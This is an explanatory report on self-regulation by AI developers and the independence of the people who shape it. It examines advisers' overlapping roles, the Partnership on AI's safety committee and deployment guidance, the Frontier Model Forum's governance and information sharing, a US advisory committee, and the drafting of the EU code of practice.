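# Self-regulation by AI developers: policy advisers, industry committees and their independence

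## What is self-regulation by AI developers, and what does independence mean here?

AI developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train large general-purpose AI models. Self-regulation means that these companies set, and mostly enforce, the rules for their own conduct, either alone or through a joint body. The rules cover, for example, which tests a new model must pass before release and who outside the company can see the results. Lab employees write many of the rules, but professors, former employees and nonprofit staff also take part. Some of these people also advise governments on AI law. How much weight their advice deserves depends partly on whether they are independent of the labs, and in what sense.

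Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer by training, held several such positions at once. In her academic CV, Hadfield (2026) lists a post as senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. She was a professor of law at the University of Toronto over the same years (an earlier CV, Hadfield (2024), dates the professorship from 2018). She also sat on the Canadian government's Advisory Council on AI from 2021 to 2023 and, from 2022 to 2025, on the Safety Critical AI Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, a US nonprofit whose partners are companies, universities, media bodies and civil society groups. She held all four roles for at least part of 2022.

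Holding several posts is not misconduct, and Hadfield's were public. An undated profile, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Gillian K. Hadfield*, lists the university and the company together under her name, and the Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* includes the former OpenAI post among her career highlights. The case is useful because the ties are documented, so we can examine what they do and don't imply.

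### Three ways to make a rule

Under government regulation, public authorities make the rules and compliance is compulsory. A doctor needs a licence to practise, and the state can punish anyone who practises without one. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, count licensing among the two traditional methods of regulation, next to detailed rules with penalties attached. (Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield gave OpenAI as one of her affiliations.)

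Self-regulation leaves firms to write and enforce their own rules, which is roughly how the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, distinguishes it from other forms of regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it more narrowly as groups of firms, whole sectors or professions agreeing to act in prescribed ways, under rules they decided themselves. One example from its case studies is the Entertainment Software Rating Board, the industry body behind the age labels on video games in the United States. A safety policy that one lab writes for itself would fall outside the OECD's definition because no group agreed to it. This report uses the term in its ordinary sense, which covers both group agreements and policies written by a single lab.

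OECD (2002) describes co-regulation as a regulatory role that government and industry share, usually through a law that refers to or endorses an industry code of practice. Schemes for handling complaints against financial firms are a familiar example. An industry scheme hears the customer's complaint, but the government can make membership a condition of the firm's operating licence, so a firm that leaves the scheme can lose its licence.

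Self-regulation and government regulation can overlap. Clark and Hadfield mention a California regulation that requires any garage servicing car air conditioning to own equipment for identifying refrigerants. The equipment must meet a standard written by the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private membership organisation, which the regulation incorporates by reference. Similarly, a practice that a voluntary AI committee drafts this year may later appear in a statute, which is one reason to care who sat on the committee.

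Self-regulation does not become co-regulation just because a government is present. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, for example, but it is voluntary and no authority can enforce it.

The main reason to involve firms in making the rules is that they know things governments don't and have more money for research. Clark and Hadfield make a comparison they call coarse: Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, across all the sciences. They also point out that public rule-making is much slower than AI research. They object to self-regulation on grounds of accountability. Firms may well respond to politics, since many self-regulatory schemes exist to ward off legislation, but no elected body formally oversees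 what they do, and companies with a conflict of interest keep the power over how AI is used.

Clark and Hadfield propose a kind of co-regulation. A government would set the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk. Private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, would compete to sell regulatory services that achieve those outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy from one of them. The government would license and police the regulators rather than the labs. A regulator might be less strict with customers who can take their business elsewhere, and Clark and Hadfield treat capture and collusion as risks of the design.

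### The people who take part

Labs take part in rule-making through five main roles.

In-house policy staff are the easiest to understand, because they are employees whose job is to represent the company. Ann O'Leary, formerly chief of staff to California's governor Gavin Newsom, became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was fairly open about the interests involved in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). In his account, AI companies need light regulation and government contracts, the government needs AI systems, and managing this mutual dependence might require some new public-private hybrid.

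Academics who also advise a company are harder to classify, because their audience may think of them only as professors. Some of these advisory posts are paid. Hadfield's CV gives the title and dates of her OpenAI post but not its terms, so it doesn't show whether she was paid.

Former lab employees also work in government and at nonprofits. Paul Christiano was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the government unit for testing advanced models.

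Committee members draft practices or give advice as part of a standing group. They may be lab staff, professors or campaigners, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a member speaks for an employer. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Head of Public Benefit, serves on an AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

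Finally, board members hold formal power inside a lab. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter leads. According to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, that committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Christiano has kept a role as technical adviser to the US government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he will recuse himself from government work on OpenAI, including model evaluations. He therefore fits three of the five descriptions (former employee in government, committee member, board member), so counting people by role would miss how much the roles overlap.

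Most criticism of these arrangements uses the term "regulatory capture". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it as an industry repeatedly steering regulation, by its own intent and action, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, New Rambler Review). *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes capture in AI as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare before public welfare.

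The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulated industry and the bodies that regulate it, in either direction. Dean Ball, for example, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and joined OpenAI in July 2026.

Capture is much harder to document than a revolving door, which consists of job changes, because someone has to say what the public interest was. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, then checking whether policy drifted from them towards what the industry wanted. This test is usable for drug approval, for example, but helps much less where a legislature hasn't yet passed a relevant law, which is where voluntary rules tend to be used.

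### Four kinds of independence

An expert can be independent in at least four different ways, and can have one kind of independence without the others.

Financial independence depends on who provides an adviser's salary, fees, shares, research grants and free access to computing power. A professor who advises a lab also has a university job, so they have less to lose by falling out with the lab, but they still have a reason to avoid a dispute if the lab pays them a substantial fee. An unpaid adviser has no fee to lose but may still hope for a grant.

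Personal independence concerns past jobs, jobs a person hopes to get, and friendships. Holding two posts leaves more evidence of these ties, because advisers and staff work and publish together. Besides the paper with Clark, Hadfield's CV lists a 2022 research agenda on the economic effects of code-writing models, which she wrote with four co-authors and OpenAI published. Such ties can outlast contracts and extend across companies. Financial News notes that Christiano once shared a home with Dario Amodei when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei is now chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so a recusal that covers only OpenAI would not address their friendship.

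Organisational independence depends on who appoints a person, who can dismiss them and who sets the agenda. A lab can end a professor's advisory post whenever it likes, but it can't remove them from their university chair. How much the chair protects their independence depends on where their advice goes. An article in a law journal is fairly safe from the lab's influence, but the lab chooses the question for a memo to its management and decides whether to read it. Committee members who hold no post at a lab can be in the same position if the firms that fund the committee also decide what it discusses.

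Intellectual independence, which depends on whose assumptions and data a person uses, is the hardest of the four to check. Someone who wants to know what an unreleased model can do may have no source except the lab that built it, and an adviser who spends five years among a lab's staff will probably come to share some of their views about which problems are urgent. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence. None of this requires payment, so a declaration of financial interests won't reveal it.

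Influence can also run from the adviser to the company. The paper on regulatory markets draws on a book that Hadfield published in 2017, the year before the OpenAI post began, so to that extent the professor brought an idea to the company. It is hard for outsiders to tell which way the influence ran, because in both cases they see an academic and a lab employee sign a paper and agree.

### Conflicts of interest and plain mistakes

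A conflict of interest is a tie, such as shares or a hoped-for job, that could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. One can therefore establish a conflict from contracts and CVs without knowing how it affected the person's thinking. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its lawsuit without anyone first having to decide whether she would have been unfair.

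A conflict of interest therefore does not prove bias. Clark and Hadfield had OpenAI ties between them and still wrote that self-regulation leaves too much power with firms like OpenAI. Their alternative, private regulators that compete for customers, might suit a lab better than a strict public agency would. But readers can't tell from the text what part the ties played, so they have to judge the argument on its merits. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This shows that a new board member can publish awkward criticism, but not whether they would still do so after two years on the board.

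In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, then a senior adviser at OpenAI, said that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there was "some bias", and that working at the company affected how people took his statements. The damage to credibility is separate from the bias, because an adviser could be perfectly fair and still persuade nobody outside the company.

A person without ties may also be wrong. Clark and Hadfield cite the US congressional hearings on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data from Facebook for political campaigns, as a demonstration of how little the legislators understood the technology. Financial disclosure does not correct that lack of understanding. An outsider may also be defending a reputation or a cause, or be influenced by an old newspaper story.

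Statisticians distinguish bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction, from noise, meaning errors that scatter. A tie to a lab mainly risks adding bias, while poor information adds a good deal of noise (though if everyone outside the labs relies on the same bad information, their errors will lean in one direction too). Averaging many people's advice reduces the noise but not a bias they share. Twelve lab employees on a committee may therefore know a great deal and check one another's facts very well without correcting for their shared interest.

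A UK government review of self- and co-regulation found much the same trade-off in practice, although it found the evidence hard to generalise across sectors. Involving firms in designing a scheme may bring in expertise and encourage more of them to join, but giving them too much influence risks lowering standards.

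## What has the Partnership on AI's safety-critical committee done, and who shaped its work?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has brought AI companies and some of their critics together since 2016 to work out voluntary practices. Companies founded it and still supply about half of its money. Outsiders can check some of its claims to independence because its tax filings, its rule for choosing directors and the names of the people who helped draft its main guidance for labs are public.

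### The working group and Access Now's resignation

PAI's first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as Conn reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016). Other early leaders worked for IBM, Amazon and Google. By May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society (2017) announced it was joining, PAI had organised its plans around seven themes, with safety-critical AI listed first. The term covers uses such as medicine and transport, where a failure can hurt people.

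The Safety-Critical AI Working Group first met on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018), by the Partnership on AI (PAI), lists its co-chairs as Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor, a principal researcher at Microsoft. This even split between a campaign group and a company may not have lasted long, because PAI's tax filings, collected by the news organisation ProPublica in *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, list Eckersley on PAI's own payroll in 2019. At $227,921, he was the best-paid person in that year's filing.

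PAI set out the group's task in a charter, *Safety-Critical AI*. Its questions included who defines what makes a technology safe, and how users or regulators should influence its developers' choices. The group might produce best practices, datasets, benchmarks or contests. The charter gave the group no power to inspect a company's systems or to require anything of a member.

Some members wanted more than that. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It regarded ethical principles as only a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned in 2020, after about a year as a member.

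In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an increasingly small role in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The letter also said that Access Now wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's publications could not match that position.

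PAI's membership made the policy disagreement more or less inevitable. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as VentureBeat pointed out in *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also a member, had pushed for bans. PAI tries to reach consensus, so it could hardly endorse a ban when its members were on both sides. The complaint about influence is more serious for self-regulation, because improving companies' behaviour was a large part of PAI's purpose. But it is one member's judgement after a year, and the letter gives no example of a company that ignored PAI's advice.

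Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest that PAI oversaw as evidence of progress. She also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced companies, but she declined to name them, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. More than half of PAI's 100-plus members at the time were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, but Access Now evidently still didn't have the influence it wanted.

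### From publication norms to a steering committee

PAI's next major work on safety was *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper published on 6 May 2021. It made six recommendations for publishing AI research that someone might misuse. When announcing it, PAI compared AI research to biosecurity and cybersecurity, whose researchers routinely handle information that could cause harm. Srikumar (2022) recounts in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* that PAI proposed that peer reviewers consider a paper's possible effects on society, including accidents and unintended consequences.

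PAI said the paper drew on people from across the research community, while Lancaster University's repository lists two authors, Lindley and Campbell (2021). The year before, VentureBeat wrote that PAI seldom disclosed which members contributed to its position papers.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) formed the Safety Critical AI Steering Committee in December 2022. According to its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, the members came from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, and institutes and research centres in Canada, the US and the UK. The committee guided PAI's work on practices for releasing large AI models. PAI at first called these practices Shared Protocols.

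Drafting formally started in April 2023 with a workshop that PAI and IBM hosted. A separate working group met over the summer, and PAI consulted people from more than 40 institutions. In October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, PAI released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are models on which other developers can build a wide range of applications.

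It isn't clear how the committee and the working group divided the work. PAI writes that it led the drafting together with the working group, but Wafa Ben-Hassine of Omidyar Network, who sat on the committee, said the committee had developed the guidance.

### How the deployment guidance works

A lab answers a few questions on PAI's website and gets a list of practices in return. It starts by choosing one of three model types:

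- Specialised narrow-purpose models do one thing with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- Advanced narrow and general-purpose models include chatbots, image generators and scientific models that someone could misuse.
- Paradigm-shifting or frontier models significantly exceed the current state of the art.

If a model fits more than one type, the lab should choose the more capable one.

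The lab then chooses one of four release types. Under open access, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Under restricted access, people use the model through the lab's website or an API, an interface for other software, without getting a copy. In closed development, only the lab and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release demonstrates an idea and would need a lot more work to become a product.

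PAI sorts models into three types and releases into four, which makes 12 combinations. It has 22 guidelines, and more of them apply as a model becomes more capable and more widely available. Most guidelines have baseline practices, which PAI calls the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further. All 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model under restricted access. PAI provides no list for a frontier model under open access. It advises labs to begin with staged or restricted releases, because such models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough.

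Suppose a lab plans to train a model well beyond any on the market and sell access through an API. As baseline practice, it should forecast the model's capabilities before development starts, begin with a smaller version and test that for risks, and write a "pre-systems card" describing the intended data, tests and safety evaluations before research begins. Showing the card to independent experts is only recommended, as is writing a safety case, a document that explains why the model is safe enough to develop.

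In the baseline, PAI recommends more outside scrutiny once the lab has a model to release. The lab should give external researchers enough access, computing power and time to evaluate the model, and should consult independent auditors. It should also commission outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its flaws, and select them to "ensure adequate independence". PAI suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could help develop methods for external evaluation. The lab should then publish what it tested and found, along with a "key ingredient list" that can include the model's architecture, number of parameters and computing power. It may withhold details that would be dangerous to share.

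Once customers are using the model, the lab should limit misuse, for example by verifying who they are and capping how fast they can send requests. It should monitor the model, notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it. Other guidelines concern the wider effects on society. The lab should pay the workers who label its data more than the local living wage, assess the model's effects on human rights before release, and disclose severe risks to jobs.

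A lab that took this whole list seriously would be doing a lot, but PAI leaves most of the difficult judgements to the lab, including which category its own model belongs in. For example, PAI asks for guidelines on when a model should stay unreleased but suggests no threshold. It doesn't define "sufficient" access or "adequate" independence either. One lab could give evaluators two months with the full model, another could give them a week with a filtered version, and both could claim to meet the baseline. PAI acknowledges part of the problem in a note that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge".

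Because the checks depend on a model's availability, a frontier model in closed development gets far fewer guidelines, with none on incident reporting and none on external evaluation apart from red teaming. The drawback is that outsiders know little about a powerful model that a lab uses only for its own work, though the approach is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from customers.

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI said it would take comments on its guidance until 15 January 2024 and release an updated version later that year. The guidance page lists one update, from July 2024, which announces a companion paper. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives more detail on open models and on how to share responsibility between model makers and the companies that build on their models. The 22 guidelines keep their original titles, but the definition of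 a model provider now also covers interfaces such as chatbots.

PAI had also promised to keep the categories current, but they have become dated. The examples in the middle category still include GPT-4 and Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in 2024. According to PAI, one sign of a frontier model is that its provider lets it execute commands or take actions in the real world. Many ordinary commercial products now do that, so a literal reading would put them in the top category.

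### Who wrote the guidance

PAI names 15 members of the working group, so we can count them by employer. If VentureBeat was right, PAI usually disclosed less than this in 2020.

| Type of employer | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Nonprofits and research bodies | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Centre for the Governance of AI, The Future Society |
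| PAI staff | 2 | Partnership on AI |

Company employees were a narrow majority of the whole group, and 8 of the 13 members who didn't work for PAI. Google's parent company had two of the seats. The five outside organisations all do research or policy work. None is a trade union or a civil rights group, although the guidance has sections on workers and on human rights. (The ACLU had a seat on the steering committee.)

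The count shows whose staff could have shaped the text and explained what labs can realistically do, but not who wrote which sentence, who attended, or whether the group ever voted. One well-prepared researcher may have had more effect than three company lawyers who attended one meeting. PAI also cautions that the guidance doesn't represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations. Successive drafts with the members' comments would be much better evidence of influence than a list of names.

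The companies also had different interests. Advice against open release of frontier models suits a lab that sells access through an API, but it is less convenient for Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models. Yet Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, praised the guidance as one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. The company members also endorsed some costly practices, such as outside audits and a living wage for data workers, though as voluntary advice.

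Pineau was also vice-chair of PAI's board. PAI quotes ten supporters on the guidance page, all of whom held a post on its board, its steering committee or the working group. Their praise is evidence that insiders were content with the result, which has some value given how far apart they started, but it isn't an outside review. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee, supported the guidance but also wrote that "we urgently need updated regulation" of already documented harms.

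### Board seats and money

PAI's main structural safeguard is its board. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The board began with six of each. If the board decides by majority vote, this equal split prevents the companies from outvoting the nonprofits, but it also prevents the nonprofits from passing anything that all the companies oppose.

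The rule balances directors by the legal form of their employers, which is a poor guide to who is independent of AI labs. Dario Amodei joined the board in January 2017 as a research scientist at OpenAI, which Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership* (2017) described as a nonprofit research company. He therefore almost certainly counted towards the nonprofit half, even though OpenAI was an AI lab. Conversely, when the Partnership on AI later appointed six more directors, one came from Capital One, a bank, which would count as a company even though it is not an AI lab.

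PAI says that directors approve its overall strategy but do not decide the substance of individual projects, so that they can't dictate recommendations to suit their employers. But one director, Jerremy Holland of Apple, was also one of the 15 members of the working group. He had been on the board since 2017, and on 4 October 2023, the month PAI released the guidance, he succeeded Microsoft's Horvitz as chair (Partnership on AI, 2023). Holland may have joined the working group simply as an AI researcher, and one member in 15 can't dictate much. Still, PAI's rule limits what the board does as a body and evidently doesn't stop a director from helping to write a recommendation. Jatin Aythora of the BBC has since replaced Holland, becoming the first chair from outside the founding companies.

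Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft funded the early years of the Partnership on AI (PAI) with multi-year grants. For-profit partners now contribute annually, and foundations also give money. According to PAI's annual report for 2025, 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. PAI calls itself an independent organisation to which partners contribute "but never individually dictate". To back this up, it accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, which a company can't tie to a particular project.

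This stops a company from buying a report, but a company that dislikes one can still give less the following year. How much that would hurt PAI depends on its finances. ProPublica's copies of its filings show that PAI spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023, and that its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Some of this may be bookkeeping, since a nonprofit may have to record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. In 2024 PAI had a surplus of about $650,000 on revenue of $9 million, 93% of it from donations. The companies together could clearly cause a crisis by leaving, but ProPublica's summaries don't name the donors, so they don't show whether any single company could.

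So PAI was using up its reserves in the year it drafted advice for several of its funders. No evidence has emerged that this changed the guidance, but it gave PAI a financial reason to keep the companies reasonably happy, and the board rule does not address that.

### Did labs change what they did?

Access Now doubted that PAI changed how companies behave, and PAI's own account of its influence consists largely of citations and endorsements. On its *Safety Critical AI* programme page, PAI reports that the journal Nature Machine Intelligence endorsed the 2021 recommendations in an editorial. It also reports that the recommendations informed Meta's release of OPT-175B, a large language model, and that Meta cited them, but it doesn't identify anything that Meta did differently. Meta was also one of PAI's funders.

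Evidence of adoption would be a lab starting to do something that PAI had recommended and that it wasn't already doing or about to do, ideally with some record of why. Timing makes this hard to establish. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring statements about the broader impact of papers in 2020, a year before PAI asked for peer review to cover such effects. In 2021 it switched to a checklist and asked researchers to document potential downstream consequences. Someone looking only at the later rules might credit PAI with a change that the conference had begun on its own.

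The deployment guidance has the same problem, partly because PAI intended it to help labs share and develop their "emerging internal best practices". A lab may therefore comply because the guidance drew on its existing practices. The White House had also announced voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, three months before the guidance came out. If a lab expanded its red teaming in 2024, it might have been following PAI, the White House or its own earlier plans.

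PAI has a better method for its framework on synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, video and audio. Eighteen organisations that support the framework submitted case studies, and PAI published an analysis of them. Case studies written by the firms themselves will tend to be flattering, but they at least commit a firm to a public account of what it did. PAI also promised yearly case examples for the deployment guidance, but it still describes them on the guidance page as a future plan. The page lists no lab that has agreed to follow the guidance or changed a release because of it.

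PAI has since published a progress report on how model providers document the effects of their models. According to PAI's annual report, a publication from NIST, the US standards agency, cites the progress report. PAI could plausibly have influence this way, since labs would have more reason to follow its suggestions if NIST turned them into official guidance, but a citation falls short of that.

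### The committee in 2026

It is unclear whether the committee of 2022 still exists. Gillian Hadfield, the former OpenAI adviser, says her membership ended in 2025. In September 2025 the Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* announced that "a new AI Safety Steering Committee is being formed" to continue the Partnership's work on monitoring AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. This suggests that the Partnership had replaced the old committee or was about to, though the post doesn't mention the old one. The deployment guidance is still among the resources on the Partnership's home page for its tenth anniversary, in 2026.

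Some of the participants have changed. The partner list in the annual report for 2025 includes OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose employees sat on both the steering committee and the working group. EFF, which supplied the first nonprofit co-chair, isn't on the list either.

In October 2025, PAI also launched the SAIGE Council, a group of outside experts, to make sure that PAI's work meets "the highest standards of independence and rigor". Ten of the 13 initial members worked for universities or nonprofits or had no obvious tie to an AI company. The others came from OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI member has since left that company, according to the Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council*. PAI's chief executive chairs the council. That is convenient for advice on strategy, but the council might need to criticise PAI's management, and it would be more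 independent if someone else chaired it.

PAI published the names of all 13 members, and of all 19 members of the policy committee it announced in *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* in 2023. Searches found no full list of members for either safety committee, though PAI may have published one. For the 2022 committee, PAI named some of the organisations, and a few individuals have identified themselves.

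Committee members' names matter because a person can work for more than one organisation. PAI did not include OpenAI among the organisations it listed for the committee in 2023, but Hadfield sat on the committee while she was still advising OpenAI. PAI presumably counted her, as a Toronto professor, among the research centres in Canada. That description would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed that a committee member had a tie to OpenAI.

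## What other industry groups set AI safety practices, and who controls them?

The Partnership on AI gives half its board seats to nonprofits. Labs also join company-only groups, take part in government-appointed committees, and help draft codes that support a law. These arrangements differ mainly in who decides the final text and what happens to a company that ignores it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

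Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The same six companies were members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three criteria a company must meet to join. It must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which includes publicly acknowledging that these models pose risks and having review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also promise to take part in the Forum's work and to fund it for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide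 use for at least 12 months.

These criteria exclude universities and campaign groups, however much they know about safety. They would also exclude a lab that denied there was any risk. But they don't require members to follow the practices the Forum publishes.

The Forum's members fund it through fees and control it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), so it is much smaller than the Partnership on AI. Each company has one seat on the board, and no outsiders sit on it. Four of the six directors have job titles in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum openly calls itself "industry-supported", and its US tax category is the one for business associations.

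In 2024 the Forum said a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society would also inform its work. The annual report lists the six company directors and doesn't mention an advisory board.

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports on subjects such as securing AI agents, testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and using outside assessors. Three of the briefs drew on biosafety meetings that the Forum held every two months with experts from inside and outside its member companies.

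One of the three, from March 2025, sorts the results of biosafety tests into three tiers: those a lab should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts, and those it should keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the tiers reflect the member companies' views on what outsiders should learn about the companies' own products. A lab could have a commercial reason to keep results private, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that reason from a safety reason.

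The Forum also has a policy against lobbying, though it answers government consultations, and informing policymakers can be hard to distinguish from lobbying them. Meserole told Congress that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI threats instead of "creating entirely new channels". He argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting from scratch. That may well be right, but the recommendation still favours his own organisation, which runs one of the existing channels.

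That channel dates from March 2025, when the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make weapons. A lab that finds a new way round its safeguards can warn its competitors, whose models may well have the same weakness.

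The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared such information, including collections of these prompts, and that it helped them make their models safer. It gives no number of warnings and no example of a model that a company changed as a result. Secrecy is again partly justified, because publishing the prompts would help attackers, but it means that only the members know whether a company has held back an embarrassing discovery. The Forum's founding mandate was to set up sharing with governments and others as well as between companies. For 2026, it planned to extend the existing agreement to outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies".

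The Forum's safety fund was originally more independent of the labs. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and totaled about $12 million, contributed by the four founding companies and by philanthropists including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. In November 2025 the Forum awarded the second round, more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

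An organisation whose board consists of lab employees now chooses who receives money to study the labs' models. This doesn't necessarily make the research bad. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses, and a high score would be awkward for any lab. But researchers who hope for another grant now know that the labs' association will decide who gets it.

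The Forum publishes no penalty for a member that ignores its advice. Other members could presumably complain privately or question whether the company still has a "track record of safety".

### A government committee with lab members

Officials, rather than companies, choose the members of a government advisory committee. In a 2020 law, Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president. The secretary of commerce appointed its members from companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. A company couldn't get a seat by paying for it or by meeting membership criteria. The first 27 members, appointed in 2022, included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as professors and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions. The government paid the committee's running costs.

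Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on one of the committee's working groups, which covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). He knew how labs build these systems, but his company also sold them. Of the four kinds of independence, he had organisational independence, because Anthropic could not appoint him to the group or remove him from it, but he lacked financial independence, at least on questions that affected Anthropic's business.

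The other members and openness provided most of the protection against this. A working group could propose text, but the full committee had to adopt it. US law generally requires such committees to have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their records available. But working groups that report only to the full committee can usually meet in private. This gap is significant because the people who write the first draft decide which problems it covers, and the full committee may then spend its public meeting on the wording.

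A president could ignore the committee's advice, and companies didn't have to follow a recommendation unless an official or legislator made it a rule. A lab employee on a committee like this can influence which issues the government considers, but can't write the rules alone.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest of these arrangements to co-regulation, because it supplies much of the detail that a law, the EU's AI Act, leaves open. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons, and report serious incidents. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses must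 still obey the Act and convince the European Commission of this in some other way.

The Commission, the EU's executive, ran the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, commented on the drafts, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote them. Most were academics, and the best known was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission released the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act. Because the drafts were public, outsiders can compare them line by line, which nobody can do with the Partnership on AI's deployment guidance.

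Companies that make general-purpose models could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. Other participants had to make their case in large online meetings, where they had little time to speak and could mainly submit written questions and vote for one another's.

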